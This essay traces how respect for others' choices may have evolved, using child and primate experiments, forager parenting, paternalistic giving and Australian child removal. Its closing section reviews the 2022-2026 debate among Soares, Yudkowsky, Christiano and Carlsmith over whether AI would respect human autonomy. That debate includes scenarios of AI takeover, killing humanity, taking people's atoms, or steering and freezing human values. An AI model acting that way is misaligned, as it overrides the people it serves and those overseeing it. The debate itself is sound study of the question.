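But if the hunter has promised to help chase antelope that morning, his friend can demand that he skip the hill and come. Tomasello holds that a joint commitment ends only when both partners agree to end it. So a person's standing protects the choices he has kept for himself, but his partner has a say in what he has promised to do.

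In *The moral psychology of obligation* (2020), Tomasello asks where standing came from, which Darwall's theory doesn't explain. He thinks it grew out of protest. Many animals punish or avoid an uncooperative partner. Early humans also complained, which gave the offender a chance to change his behavior voluntarily before his partner gave up on him. Unlike a beating, a complaint leaves the offender to decide what to do. This already involves a little respect for his choice, although he knows he may lose his partner if he chooses badly.

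### Sharing marbles after pulling a rope

The best-known evidence for the account comes from a sharing experiment by Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), reported in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*. They put pairs of German children in front of a box containing marbles that the children could use in a game. In one condition, the two children had to pull a rope together to bring the marbles within reach. One child always ended up with three marbles and the other with one. The researchers tested whether the lucky child would hand one over.

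In the first study, with 48 two- and three-year-olds, children of both ages evened out the marbles more often after pulling together to get them than after finding them already divided. The second study, with 144 children, added a condition in which each child pulled a separate rope. Three-year-olds shared more after joint work than after separate work, so effort alone didn't explain the difference. Two-year-olds shared at about the same rate in all conditions.

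To test whether children share only to keep a partner pulling on the next turn, Hamann and colleagues ran their third study with 48 three-year-olds who had confirmed that there would be no next turn. The child with more marbles evened them out in 9 of the 12 pairs that had worked together and in 3 of the 12 that had worked side by side.

The researchers then tested 12 chimpanzees with grapes and a more complicated device. One grape fell onto a seesaw, and the lucky animal could tip the seesaw towards itself or its partner. In the first version, the partner could also tip the seesaw, and took the grape in 63% of trials. The lucky animal never gave it away. When only the lucky animal could tip the seesaw, it took the grape in 98% of trials. When it couldn't get the grape for itself, it gave the grape to its partner in 17% of trials. Working together made no difference in any version.

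The comparison between species is imperfect, as chimpanzees might have shared less because they were dealing with food or didn't understand the seesaw. In National Geographic's *Children share when they work together, chimps do not*, Hamann answers that children love the marbles and were eager to keep them when they hadn't collaborated. She told Science News, for *Kids share, chimps stash*, that the chimpanzees thoroughly understood how to use the device. The same article mentions capuchin monkeys that share food, though not equally, after pulling a tray together, so joint work may encourage some sharing in other primates too.

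An earlier experiment with chimpanzees shows why sharing matters for cooperation. Pairs often worked together to pull in a board with a pile of food at each end. When all the food was in the middle, the dominant animal often took it, and the other stopped helping. Three-year-old children given the same task kept working together in both cases.

These results fit Tomasello's account. But although the third study ruled out another turn at the rope, the lucky child still faced a partner from the same kindergarten, who could complain now or refuse to play later. All the children were German, so the experiment doesn't show whether children elsewhere would respond to joint work the same way.

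### Fair shares and foolish choices

The marble experiment also tests fairness, which isn't the same as respect for autonomy. The child with one marble presumably wanted another, so giving it to him satisfied both his wishes and his interests. Tomasello cites a later study by Corbit and colleagues (2017), *Children's collaboration induces fairness rather than generosity*. A child can divide marbles fairly and still tell his partner what to do with his share.

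Experiments on leaving a joint activity come a little closer. When an adult stops in the middle of a game, 18-month-olds try to get her to start again. In a 2009 study by Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues, three-year-olds who had made a joint commitment with a partner and then needed to break away from it "took leave" by saying or signalling something before they went. Tomasello and colleagues interpret this as acknowledging the commitment and asking to be excused from it.

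A child who asks to be excused treats her partner as having a claim on her, but that claim limits what she may do. Her partner would show respect for autonomy more clearly if he let her go even though he wanted her to stay and thought she was making a mistake.

A better test could adapt the experiment in which five-year-olds refused a request for chocolate that would make the recipient sick. Some pairs of children would first pull in the snacks together, while others would pull separately. If respect grows out of joint work, children should override a partner's request less often than a stranger's. But a child who has come to care about her partner might override his request more often.

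### Is it bargaining with a different psychology?

The two accounts give similar ultimate causes. Anyone who took too much of the food or did too little of the work would lose his partners and go hungry, so selection worked through other people's power to leave. *Naturalizing Tomasello's history of morality* (Pettit, 2018) sets out the book's argument in 32 steps, one of which is that foragers choosing partners had "more or less equal bargaining power". Tomasello adds that they recognised each other as equals partly for strategic reasons and partly because the work made their equality obvious.

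Tomasello can't easily explain equal sharing without bargaining power. Suppose two men bring home ten kilos of meat together. If the weaker man can't find another partner, he will accept any share better than what he would get alone. The more he needs the hunt, the worse the terms he will take, so mutual need by itself doesn't lead to equal shares. It does so only if the weaker man can find another partner, or if the stronger man is no better able to hold out for more.

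The accounts differ more about what went on in people's minds. A bargainer can regard his partner purely as someone who might leave, whereas Tomasello's forager thinks of the two of them as "we" and judges both by the same standard. This way of thinking would be a different proximate cause of respect, but it could still have evolved because of bargaining.

Weapons offer one way to tell the accounts apart. Tomasello and colleagues argue that so many modern foragers hunt alone because bows and spears let one man kill what once took a group. If so, weapons made people need their partners less, but also made it more dangerous to order anyone about. The bargaining account would then predict more respect for other people's choices once bows spread, while Tomasello's first step would predict less. The Hadza, whose men can hunt alone and easily leave camp, are famous for refusing orders, which favours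 the bargaining account. Tomasello could reply that by then the group's norms protected everyone, whether or not they hunted together.

Joint hunting may also have been less necessary than the account requires. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, commenting on the 2012 paper, objected that the stag hunt fits neither the solitary big-game hunting of some living foragers nor the scavenging that Tomasello and colleagues describe. The philosopher Kim Sterelny liked the core hypothesis but thought free riding was a problem from the start, because even in a small party facing a leopard, each man would rather someone else stood closest to it. Tomasello and colleagues call their account speculative.

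Hawkes prefers the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's theory, which Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) discuss in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. Human mothers relied on others to help raise their children, so infants who were better at winning adults' attention were more likely to survive. This could explain why humans are so sociable before they are old enough to forage. But an infant isn't its carer's equal, so the theory would explain why people engage with one another's minds but not why they defer to one another's decisions. Tomasello and colleagues reply that skills useful to adults often begin to develop in childhood, and that shared childcare requires much less coordination than a hunt.

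People could have needed each other for other things. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, suggest that early human ancestors cooperated to drive off predators, care for children and get through food shortages. A man too old to hunt might still have watched for leopards. The more ways there were to be useful, the fewer people would have lacked any standing as partners.

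### After the hunt is over

If respect began because people needed each other to get food, the marble experiment suggests that it can outlast that need. The three-year-olds shared marbles with partners they didn't depend on for survival. But the sharing did depend on having just worked together. Children who had pulled separate ropes were mostly content to keep three marbles.

Tomasello and colleagues say that among early humans the special "we" lasted only as long as the foraging trip. An injured hunter who couldn't go out again would then lose his standing as a partner. The later spread of this "we" to the whole group could protect him, because he would still be a member even if he never hunted again.

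The group can also make it harder for him to live as he likes. Tomasello and colleagues point out that when everyone depends on the group, people may see anyone who breaks its conventions as a danger to it. Even three-year-olds often object when someone breaks the rules of a game. If the whole camp is one joint activity, a man who risks his life on the hill risks something that partly belongs to everyone else. Tomasello expects norms to encourage collaboration and helping, and hiding the man's spear to keep him safe can be a way of helping. A group can have a norm against giving orders, as the Paliyan do, but Tomasello's account doesn't explain why it would.

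Pettit finds the story of how people came to cooperate persuasive, but thinks it works just as well without moral concepts. Early humans could have been disposed to share equally, complain about cheats and make up after quarrels without having any idea of respect or desert. Similarly, we might say that a dog feels guilty about eating the children's chocolate without supposing that it understands guilt. Pettit suggests that the idea of what one "ought" to do might have come from older people teaching the young and presenting their instructions as more than personal wishes.

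If Pettit is right, joint work could have produced people who treated their partners as equals without thinking that anyone had a right to equal treatment. They would have no reason to treat someone they would never work with the same way. A person who had the idea of standing could ask whether strangers have it too. Darwall thinks they do, because anyone who can make demands and answer for his own conduct has standing, whether or not he is anyone's partner. Hume's weak creatures, who are rational and feel resentment, would probably qualify. Tomasello is describing how people actually think, and he says only that they may or may not apply their moral attitudes to outsiders and animals.

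## Respect shown to those who cannot hit back: monkeys, forager children and anonymous recipients

Monkeys that live in strict ranks offer a simple test of whether strength decides who gets respect. A dominant animal can usually take what it wants from a weaker one, so if it holds back, something other than the likely outcome of a fight may be protecting the owner.

### What a dominant monkey leaves alone

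Hamadryas baboons live in harems, each with one leading male, and many harems sleep on the same cliffs. In 1974 the Swiss primatologist Hans Kummer and two colleagues published a study of why males living so close together rarely fight over females. Brosnan reports in *Property in Non-human Primates* (2011) that males don't mate with females in another male's harem or try to claim them, although the harems meet every day.

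This respect is between males. A female has much less say because her leader herds her and keeps her close, but her preferences have some effect. In laboratory tests on six males and six females, low- and middle-ranking males were more likely to leave a pair alone if the female preferred the male she was with. The two highest-ranking males did not follow this pattern. A female who wants to be elsewhere takes effort to herd and may run off, so a male who can't easily control her gains little by taking her. This gives her a little influence, even though she would lose any fight.

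An online post, *Discussion of Kummer's (1995) book on the hamadryas baboon*, quotes Kummer as calling this consideration "a first evolutionary step on the road to a more egalitarian society". But he doubted that a rival had to understand what the female wanted. The rival might have noticed only that her partner acted more determined when she wanted to stay with him.

In 1985, Sigg and Falett tested whether hamadryas baboons would take food from lower-ranking animals. They gave a low-ranking animal a can of food for five minutes while a higher-ranking one watched from the next cage, then let the watcher in. According to Gintis's summary, quoted by Econlib, males never took the can from other males within half an hour. Dominant males took it from females two thirds of the time, and dominant females took it from other females half the time. Females tended to leave the can alone when the owner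 was one or two ranks below them, and to take it when the gap was three or more.

Kummer thought that adult males find it hard to make friends because each fears the other's canine teeth. If the same fear protects a subordinate male's food, these results seem to fit the strength threshold in the contest models, because a weaker male can still do serious damage, while a female can't do much to a male. The general statement that dominant baboons respect the possessions of weaker ones therefore has a large exception.

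In a 1991 study by Kummer and Marina Cords, a dominant long-tailed macaque usually left an object alone if a subordinate was holding it and could carry it away. It usually took the object if the experimenters had tied it to the floor, or if a string trailed from it beyond the owner's immediate area. Sitting beside the object did not protect a macaque's possession of it, though this was enough among hamadryas baboons, where having held the object earlier was sometimes enough too. Brosnan suggests that baboons evolved a wider idea of possession because a male's females are usually near him but out of his grip.

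The macaques may have been protected only because an owner can run away with an object instead of fighting for it. Kummer and Cords proposed instead that other monkeys help to enforce a norm in favour of owners. Screaming attracts supporters, and macaques more often challenged older owners, which are less likely to scream. Ravens similarly attack birds that steal from another raven. If Kummer and Cords are right, a weak macaque depends on allies, much as a weak man does in Boehm's account of forager camps, and would lose that protection if it could no longer call for help.

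Wild chimpanzees can also keep their food in front of the highest-ranking male. Jane Goodall, who studied them in Tanzania, thought an owner might succeed because it wanted the food so badly. De Waal suggested that high-ranking animals don't take the food because they want to keep the others as grooming or mating partners. Neither explanation requires the dominant animal to recognise the owner's claim to the food.

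### Taking food through a wall

To find out whether apes respect a claim when they have nothing to fear, researchers have to keep the owner from fighting back or running off with the food. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues did this in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership* (2019), testing eight chimpanzees and seven bonobos in 14 pairs. The apes in each pair sat in separate rooms with an apparatus between them. Each ape pushed two pieces of food, wrapped in its own colour of paper, along a transparent tube until the food dropped onto trays that either ape could pull in. In half the sessions, one ape had to wait 45 seconds before it could reach the trays.

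The ape that went first took all four pieces in 85% of bonobo trials and 95% of chimpanzee trials. Even when both could reach the trays at once, apes took their partner's pieces about as often as their own. Whether the owner was the dominant ape of the pair made no detectable difference, perhaps because neither animal could touch the other.

Kanngiesser and colleagues then gave a similar task to 28 four-year-olds from kindergartens in an eastern German city, with gummy bears as the reward. A child who went first took everything in only 4% of trials. Children took something of their partner's in 32 of 224 trials, and gave it back in 18 of those. When they talked about the rewards while collecting them, they mostly talked about whose they were and almost never mentioned fairness. The experimenter had avoided words such as "yours" so as not to suggest ownership.

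The comparison isn't quite even, because a child who took everything could have faced a complaint, as in the marble experiment. The children were in the same room as each other and the experimenter, although she turned her back. Dominance made no detectable difference among the children either, but a sample of 14 pairs would probably have revealed only a large effect.

Younger children may pay more attention to strength. In a 1982 study that Gintis describes, observers at a day care centre recorded children's attempts to take objects from each other. Whether the holder resisted depended mainly on which child was dominant among toddlers, but among three-year-olds it depended mainly on whether the other child had been playing with the object in the previous minute. Dominance still helped children of both ages to get what they reached for.

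### Infants with knives

Small children are easier to overrule than anyone else, and parents have an unusually strong reason to overrule them, because they want their children to survive. Many foragers still hold back. Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, write that the Aka do not coerce others or tell them what to do, "including children". The Aka also attach little importance to rank by age.

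Lew-Levy, Milks and colleagues (2020), in *Where innovations flourish*, found the same attitude in ethnographies of many forager societies. Parents rarely interfere with young children, even when they play with sharp knives or near a fire. Among the Nayaka of south India, parents believe that babies feed themselves, and three-year-olds move between relatives' homes and try out tools as they like. Even when an adult teaches, people mostly think the learner decides whether to listen. Lew-Levy and colleagues warn that not every description fits every group.

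The restraint has limits too. Hewlett and Roulette filmed ten Aka infants, aged 12 to 14 months, for an hour each, to find out whether adults teach them anything. The behaviors they looked for included adults handing an infant a knife or machete, and perhaps staying to watch. They also included moving an infant who was heading into a fire, making displeased sounds at one who pointed a knife at somebody, and setting an infant a small task such as carrying something across the camp. So a ban on coercion may still allow adults to step in when a baby is in danger. Stepping in then shows little disrespect, as when a friend stops the hunter from walking off a cliff in the dark.

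In other societies, adults routinely command children. Lew-Levy and colleagues note that farmers and herders living next to foragers usually don't share the foragers' respect for personal autonomy. A 1959 comparison by Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon found that herding and farming societies tended to train children to be obedient and responsible, while hunting and fishing societies put more weight on self-reliance and achievement. Goats and crops need daily care, and children can do much of that work.

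### Four reasons to leave a child alone

A one-year-old can't retaliate, so the bargaining account seems to predict that adults would control her completely. There are at least four possible explanations for why Aka adults don't. The table gives a prediction and a possible refutation for each.

| Explanation | When adults should interfere less | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults apply to children a rule they learned among themselves | when adults in that society leave one another alone | children are free where adults take orders |
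| Children gain from early self-reliance | when a child can learn something useful and the likely injury is small | adults give way as readily when there is nothing to learn |
| The child is a future ally | when she is likely to survive and stay nearby | adults defer as much to a sickly child, or one who will move away |
| Adults empathise with the child | when they feel for her and understand what she wants | equally loving parents elsewhere give orders |

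Self-reliance is the explanation that Lew-Levy and colleagues develop most fully. Foragers' wild food supply varies by season and year, and children who explore on their own may become more inventive adults. A survey of 20 hunter-gatherer societies found more varied toolkits where the food supply was riskier. Gidra parents in Papua New Guinea give children small, well-made bows and expect them to work out how to make their own. By about age 14, the children make them skilfully.

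There is less evidence that freedom makes children inventive. Recently settled San children in southern Africa have done poorly in experiments in which they had to make a new tool, as have children in Western cities. Lew-Levy and colleagues reply that such tests underrate children who have never handled the materials, and that children invent more in groups than alone. But if adults give children freedom only to make them self-reliant, the practice has little to do with respect for autonomy. A mother who lets her daughter hold a knife because a small cut will teach her something is acting for her daughter's good. Observers could test this explanation by checking whether adults also let children make choices that teach them nothing, such as which relative to sleep beside.

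Keeping a future ally happy is a weaker reason for parents to respect a very young child's choices, because any return comes years later. Suppose a parent gives up 1 unit of benefit today by not interfering, and a grateful child would return 3 in fifteen years. If each independently has an even chance of living that long, the expected return is 3/4, less than the parent gave up. The child is also unlikely to remember who took a knife from her when she was one. The explanation works better for older children, who can hold a grudge and will soon bring home food.

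Forager children may have some power, though. A Nayaka three-year-old who dislikes how one relative treats her can go to another. Hewlett and Roulette report that 90% of Aka mothers say other women nurse their young babies, so even an infant doesn't depend on only one adult. Children raised by many people are in a better position than Hume's weaker creatures, who had nowhere to go.

Empathy probably helps foragers respond to what children want. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite studies of the Aka, Batek, Paliyan and Inuit which suggest that constant holding and nursing on demand let parents wait for the infant to act before they respond. But farmers who give their children orders presumably love them too. Unless farmers understand their children less well or care about them less, empathy can't explain why the two kinds of society treat children differently.

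A rule learned among adults fits that difference best. Hewlett and Roulette list autonomy, equality and sharing among a few basic ideas that run through most of Aka life. People who hear every day that nobody may give orders might find it strange to make an exception for children. The influence may also run the other way, with children whom nobody ordered about growing into adults who can't stand taking orders. Researchers could try to tell which explanation is right by following forager families who take up farming or paid work. If adults begin to give each other orders before they begin to command their children, the rule probably came from relations among adults.

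### Patches for a smoker who would rather have cash

An anonymous recipient has almost no power over the donor, because the recipient can't thank the donor, complain or refuse to cooperate later. The donor is at least generous enough to give. In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) let people donate either money or nicotine patches to a diabetes patient who smoked. The patient was willing to pay something for patches, but less than they cost in a shop. Suppose patches cost $10 and he would pay $6 for them. A donor who cared only about what the patient wanted would give him the $10, because he could then buy something he valued more.

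Donors gave more to the patient when they could decide what the gift would do. In a comparison between separate groups, donations were 40% larger on average when the gift was patches than when it was money. When donors could give both, more than 90% of donations were patches. Jacobsson and colleagues got similar results when they changed the description of the task, offered food stamps instead of money, or offered exercise instead of patches.

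In *Paternalistic giving* (Gangadharan, Grossman and colleagues, 2018), donors of every type preferred to give in kind, although how much they restricted the recipient depended on why they were giving. *Paternalism and Ethnicity in Giving* (Jones, 2017) let donors choose among recipients from different ethnic groups. More of them chose Indigenous Australians when they could restrict how the recipient used the gift. Almost 60% of donors imposed a restriction even when doing so came at a cost.

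One reason may be that people think others are less capable than themselves. In *The Paradox of Helping*, Behavioral Scientist reports an experiment in which participants chose between paternalistic and less restrictive versions of six policies. They chose the paternalistic version 28% of the time for themselves, 38% for another employee and 65% for a child. They also rated their own abilities above those of the average employee. In another experiment, information that made recipients in East Africa seem mentally weaker could change how the more than 500 donors gave. So the ability to think about other minds can make people more controlling if they think poorly of those minds.

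This fits the finding that the Choice Architects in Cologne acted on their own ideals when they limited strangers' options. Ambuehl and colleagues also found that participants' laboratory behavior predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies, so the habit extends beyond small sums in an experiment.

A restricted gift is still much milder than hiding a spear, because the patient loses nothing he had before. The money belongs to the donor until he hands it over, so he may reasonably think he has some say in how it is spent. He could refuse to pay for cigarettes and still never think of stopping the patient from buying them himself.

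People also restrict how a gift can be used when the recipient could retaliate. In *Directed Giving* (2016), an experiment in urban Mozambique, the recipient was the person closest to the giver outside the giver's household. Givers gave much of their donation as goods, and gave more in total when they had that option. Their comments afterwards suggested that they wanted to control how the recipient used the gift. A close friend can retaliate against an interfering giver, but may not think the gift is worth a quarrel.

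Researchers could measure respect more directly by allowing donors to leave the decision to the recipient. Ambuehl (2023), in *Paternalism in the Welfare State*, describes an American experiment in which respondents decide whether a person on food stamps receives food, gift cards or a choice between the two. A respondent who thinks food would be better but still offers the choice treats the recipient as the friend treats the hunter when he argues with him but leaves the spear where it is.

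### Protectors who took children away

Australian governments promised Aboriginal people care but also had a degree of control over them that no donor has. In 1905 Western Australia passed a law for the "better protection and care" of its Aboriginal inhabitants. It made the Chief Protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child under 16 and let the government move Aboriginal adults to reserves and keep them there. Other parts of Australia had similar laws, and for much of the twentieth century officials took Aboriginal children from their families. The 1997 report *Bringing Them Home* estimated that between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children were removed this way between 1910 and 1970.

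In *A Scoping Review of Australian Aboriginal Early Relational Health Knowledge Systems*, McNeair, Chamberlain and colleagues (2026) describe child-rearing in which many other women support a mother and baby, and the wider community shares in the care. They say that forced removal policies ignored and undervalued these practices, and that Western attachment theories have focused on a child's bond with one parent, usually the mother. An official who thought a child needed one mother in one house could have mistaken shared care for neglect.

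The protectors' promises can't be taken at face value. Some officials hoped that Aboriginal people would disappear as a separate people by being absorbed into the white population, and many removed children became cheap servants. But some of those who ran the system seem to have believed they were helping. Because the law gave the families no way to correct them, even sincere protectors could do great harm without learning from the people they harmed.

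This history fits the bargaining account in that settlers took control of Aboriginal families after conquest had destroyed most of the families' power to resist. They still had some power. In 1946 hundreds of Aboriginal workers in the Pilbara region of Western Australia walked off sheep stations that depended on their labour, and some stayed out for three years. Yet the state ended its guardianship of Aboriginal children in 1963, when Aboriginal people were still a small minority with little political power. Their own campaigns probably contributed, as did other Australians who came to think the law was wrong. The repeal is hard to explain with a version of the bargaining account that leaves no room for persuasion.

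### Which predictions held up

The bargaining account correctly predicts that apes take everything when their partners can't reach them, that male baboons rob females but not other males, and that conquerors control the people they defeat. It also predicts that adults order small children about, but Aka adults don't. Its defenders can say that adults have extended to children their habit of respecting one another's choices, but then the habit should weaken where adults no longer treat one another as equals. The difference between foragers and their farming neighbours supports this, although the farmers also need different work from their children.

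The empathy account predicts that people will help those who can do nothing for them, and the donors did. It also predicts that weakness by itself won't reduce respect for someone's choices, which fits the results less well. Donors were generous but also controlling, and people were readiest to restrict those whose judgement they trusted least. The experiments count against the idea that empathy reliably leads to respect, but they don't show that it never does, since some donors may have given cash because they understood what the patient wanted.

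Tomasello's interdependence account has a more mixed record. It can explain why settlers, who did not treat Aboriginal people as members of their own group, denied them the standing they gave one another. It does less well at explaining why nearly all the four-year-olds in the gummy bear experiment left their partner's rewards in place, even though each child had worked alone. In the marble experiment, by contrast, three-year-olds shared much less after separate work than after joint work. Perhaps children need a partnership to feel that they owe someone a share, but not to recognize that something belongs to another person. Aka infants are harder to explain, because they have never been anyone's partner in a hunt. Tomasello would have to rely on his later stage, in which belonging to the group is enough, and explain why some groups give their youngest members so much more freedom than others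 do.

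## The dispute over AI, 2022 to 2026: would a mind that never needed us respect our choices?

The settlers, donors and parents in these cases descended, like everyone else, from people who needed other people. An AI system has no such ancestors. If one could run its own power stations and repair its own machines, it would have as little use for partners as the strong man who gains nothing from anyone else. A disposition inherited from ancestors who did need partners might still restrain him, but the AI system would not have inherited one. Since 2022, AI researchers and philosophers have argued about whether such a system would care what people want. They mostly argue about kindness or human survival, so only some of their arguments bear on respect for autonomy.

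### Soares's four propositions

Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it so that its behaviour scores better, rather than writing its aims into it by hand. Some researchers hope that a system trained among others, and rewarded for getting on with them, will come to care about what they want for its own sake. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, disputes this in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He acknowledges that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, which suggests that people who really care about others, and can show it, benefit from it. But he gives four reasons not to expect the same of AI.

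The first proposition is that niceness helped our ancestors form alliances and win trust, but other traits could do the same. A reputation for honesty might be enough, or a mind that others can easily read. A man who always kept his agreements could be as good a hunting partner as one who was fond of his companions. This is the proposition that matters most for the bargaining account, because partner choice favours anyone whom others want as a partner, whatever his reasons for behaving well.

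Soares also argues that human niceness depends on many details, such as how much of another person's aims we take on, how patient we are and what we count as cheating. He distinguishes "live and let live" tolerance from closer friendship. That difference could decide what happens to the hunter's spear, since a mind that was very fond of the hunter but not very tolerant would hide it.

His third proposition is that people may understand one another with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone's pain is itself a little painful. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might represent people quite differently from how it represents itself.

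Finally, Soares expects a capable AI to notice conflicts among its own aims and resolve them. Suppose it is nice only when a person is in front of its camera. Many people who noticed such a gap in themselves would try to care about distant strangers too, but the AI might resolve the conflict by ceasing to be nice at all.

Soares concedes that each of his examples is implausible. He wants to show that small differences between minds can lead to large differences in behaviour, and he does show that respect for others isn't guaranteed. But this kind of argument doesn't establish how likely respect is. Reflection can also improve people. In one of his examples, someone who enjoys sneering at outsiders has a slight doubt about it, thinks it over and stops.

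### Lucky accidents, added or multiplied

Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, lists some of the accidents that he and Yudkowsky think made people kind. In their account, our ancestors needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a template and pretend to be the other person. The pretence affected their own feelings, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. This is close to the mechanism in Sotala's preference fulfillment hypothesis, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a shortcut available only to a creature whose neighbours have the same kind of brain.

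Yudkowsky and Soares also trace our feelings for friends and relatives to accidents. Friendship, they write, derives distantly from the need for allies in a tribe. Our ancestors also weren't clever enough to work out exactly who was related to whom, so affection for family and friends blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens who were good at arithmetic before they became social might feel loyalty only in proportion to shared genes. Even with this general goodwill, people needed particular ideas to extend it to everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give Christian universalism a large part in the ending of slavery, and doubt that people would have ended it whatever course history took.

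In an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, in Read the Sequences, a speaker in a dialogue argues that people gain more strength from true friends than from allies who stay only while things go well. Baumard and colleagues similarly argue that people prefer sincere partners. If this is right, human sincerity depended on having neighbours who were worth befriending and hard to fool.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human approval, thinks a list like this supports the opposite conclusion. By his own summary, Yudkowsky's list has about ten items, including that humans trade favours, that they use empathy to model one another, and that evolution stopped optimizing them soon after they became clever. Christiano replies that if ten unrelated things each made humans somewhat kinder, another sort of mind will probably have a different set of things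 that make it somewhat kinder.

Christiano is right if the effects of the causes add together. Suppose that ten independent causes each contribute a random amount of kindness, with the same average and the same spread. The average total is ten times that of a single cause, but the spread is only √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Relative to the average, kindness therefore varies about a third as much as it would with one cause, and a mind with almost none would be rare. But if kindness requires all ten causes, and each has an even chance of being present, the probability of kindness is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Christiano thinks the causes look additive, and religion, for example, could probably contribute to kindness without poor arithmetic. But his calculation assumes that AI training draws on causes of roughly the same strength, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

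A mind that never needed us may be less likely to respect our choices than to be kind to us. Several of the listed causes, such as empathy and affection for kin, make people care about one another's welfare. Trading favours comes closer to explaining why people tolerate one another's decisions, but of all the listed causes it depends most directly on both sides having something to offer.

### A trillionth of the world's resources

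Christiano made that argument during a long online exchange with Soares in 2023. Soares had written that goodwill towards all minds, however alien, is a human value, which an AI wouldn't pick up automatically. Christiano accepted this but objected to the suggestion that an AI in control of the world would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

Christiano defined kindness narrowly, as caring whether the weak agents who happen to exist get what they want, and his argument required very little of it. He thought humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90% confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth. In a world economy of roughly $100 trillion a year, a millionth is $100 million and a trillionth is $100. Such small amounts would hardly affect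 natural selection, so he thought nobody could settle the matter by asking what selection favours. The only intelligent species we know has some kindness of this sort, and he found it odd to be so sure that the next kind of mind would have a million times less.

Soares doubted that humans respect the choices of weaker creatures. He might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that if people met a young alien civilization, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. So a small preference for giving the weak what they want may get no resources, because there is usually a similar goal that the powerful like better.

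They were arguing about paternalism, although neither man used the word. Soares's humans are like the friend who wants the hunter to have a good life and has his own idea of what that is.

Christiano answered that when ordinary people want to help someone and find that he hates their help, they try something else. He imagined weak creatures discussing whether the humans who are about to arrive will kill them. One hopes that the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about how the creatures should live, and will transform their society in a way the creatures would find as bad as being murdered. Christiano thought the second creature was wrong about humans. In practice, he said, respecting someone's preferences often involves "ideas like autonomy and self-determination".

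Human behaviour partly supports both Soares and Christiano. Soares would have expected donors to choose patches for the diabetic smoker, and officials to remove Aboriginal children in the name of protection. But many of the Choice Architects in Cologne left every option open, and Aka adults rarely overrule even small children. Christiano's argument also requires only that a few people have a little respect for others' choices. However, the money people spend on animals mostly goes to keeping them alive or sparing them pain, so it is weak evidence of whether people let animals decide anything.

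A tiny amount of kindness also protects people only when an AI would gain very little from interfering, compared with what they would lose. If an AI gives people's wishes a millionth of the weight it gives its own, it leaves them alone only when their loss would be more than a million times its gain. Christiano allowed for this, saying that people don't kill cows for no reason but do kill them when it helps achieve something else.

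### What each of them conceded

Soares agreed early on that if an AI cared about people in exactly the right way, even a trillionth of its resources might give those alive today an enjoyable future. By the end, he thought it somewhat more likely than he had before, with a chance of at least one in a thousand, that an AI would keep people and "warp" them in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. He also accepted that predicting everyone's death might mislead people if the prediction left out stranger outcomes, such as an AI storing their brains and running them later.

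Christiano conceded that Yudkowsky had a good point in saying that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer. He agreed that if the training included enough cases in which kindness was a serious disadvantage, the AI would eventually stop being kind. He added that some utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, might help a weaker species in a way that the species found as bad as murder. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

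They still disagreed about how hard it is to do right by someone. Soares pointed out that people's preferences aren't consistent. Someone might agree to each step of a process and end up somewhere he would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager who could make his present philosophy permanent might ruin his life. Another participant asked why a powerful helper worried about this couldn't simply leave the weaker party alone. He took "doing right by" a person to mean whatever that person would mean by it. This simple rule comes close to respect for autonomy, but someone left alone still needs land, food and sunlight, which a powerful AI could want for something else.

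Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected that if he thought about kindness for long enough, he would lose interest in giving special consideration to whoever happened to be alive over all the other minds that could exist. Christiano didn't think most people would give up their concern for existing creatures. Someone could be very benevolent and still be willing to replace people with better ones, but that willingness is incompatible with respecting people's choices.

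### Seven bad ways to give people what they want

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI has a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. They describe seven ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish, so humanity would end the first time someone wished for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steer their development towards something it likes better. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for these worms, which far outnumber humans.

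Only some of the seven outcomes are failures of respect. An AI that steers people's development or freezes their values overrules them. The wish-granting AI does what people ask, but in doing so it gives each person power over everyone else. The hunter wanted nobody to take his spear, which is much less than wanting his wishes granted. An AI that only protected people from one another's interference would avoid several of these outcomes. It would still have to decide who counts as a person and what counts as interference, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it is unlikely to decide as we would.

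They call the seven outcomes examples, not predictions. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, though they don't claim to be certain. They also think that values other than human ones matter. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that their own values are broad and cosmopolitan, and that they expect AIs not to fulfil those values.

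### Carlsmith on other people's backyards

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, looks more closely at what human niceness consists of. Clippy is the standard imaginary example of a dangerous AI, which wants only to make paperclips and takes everyone's atoms to do it. Having a better goal than making paperclips doesn't make anyone safe to live with. Carlsmith points out that someone who wanted only to fill the universe with happiness would have the same reason to take people's atoms, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness.
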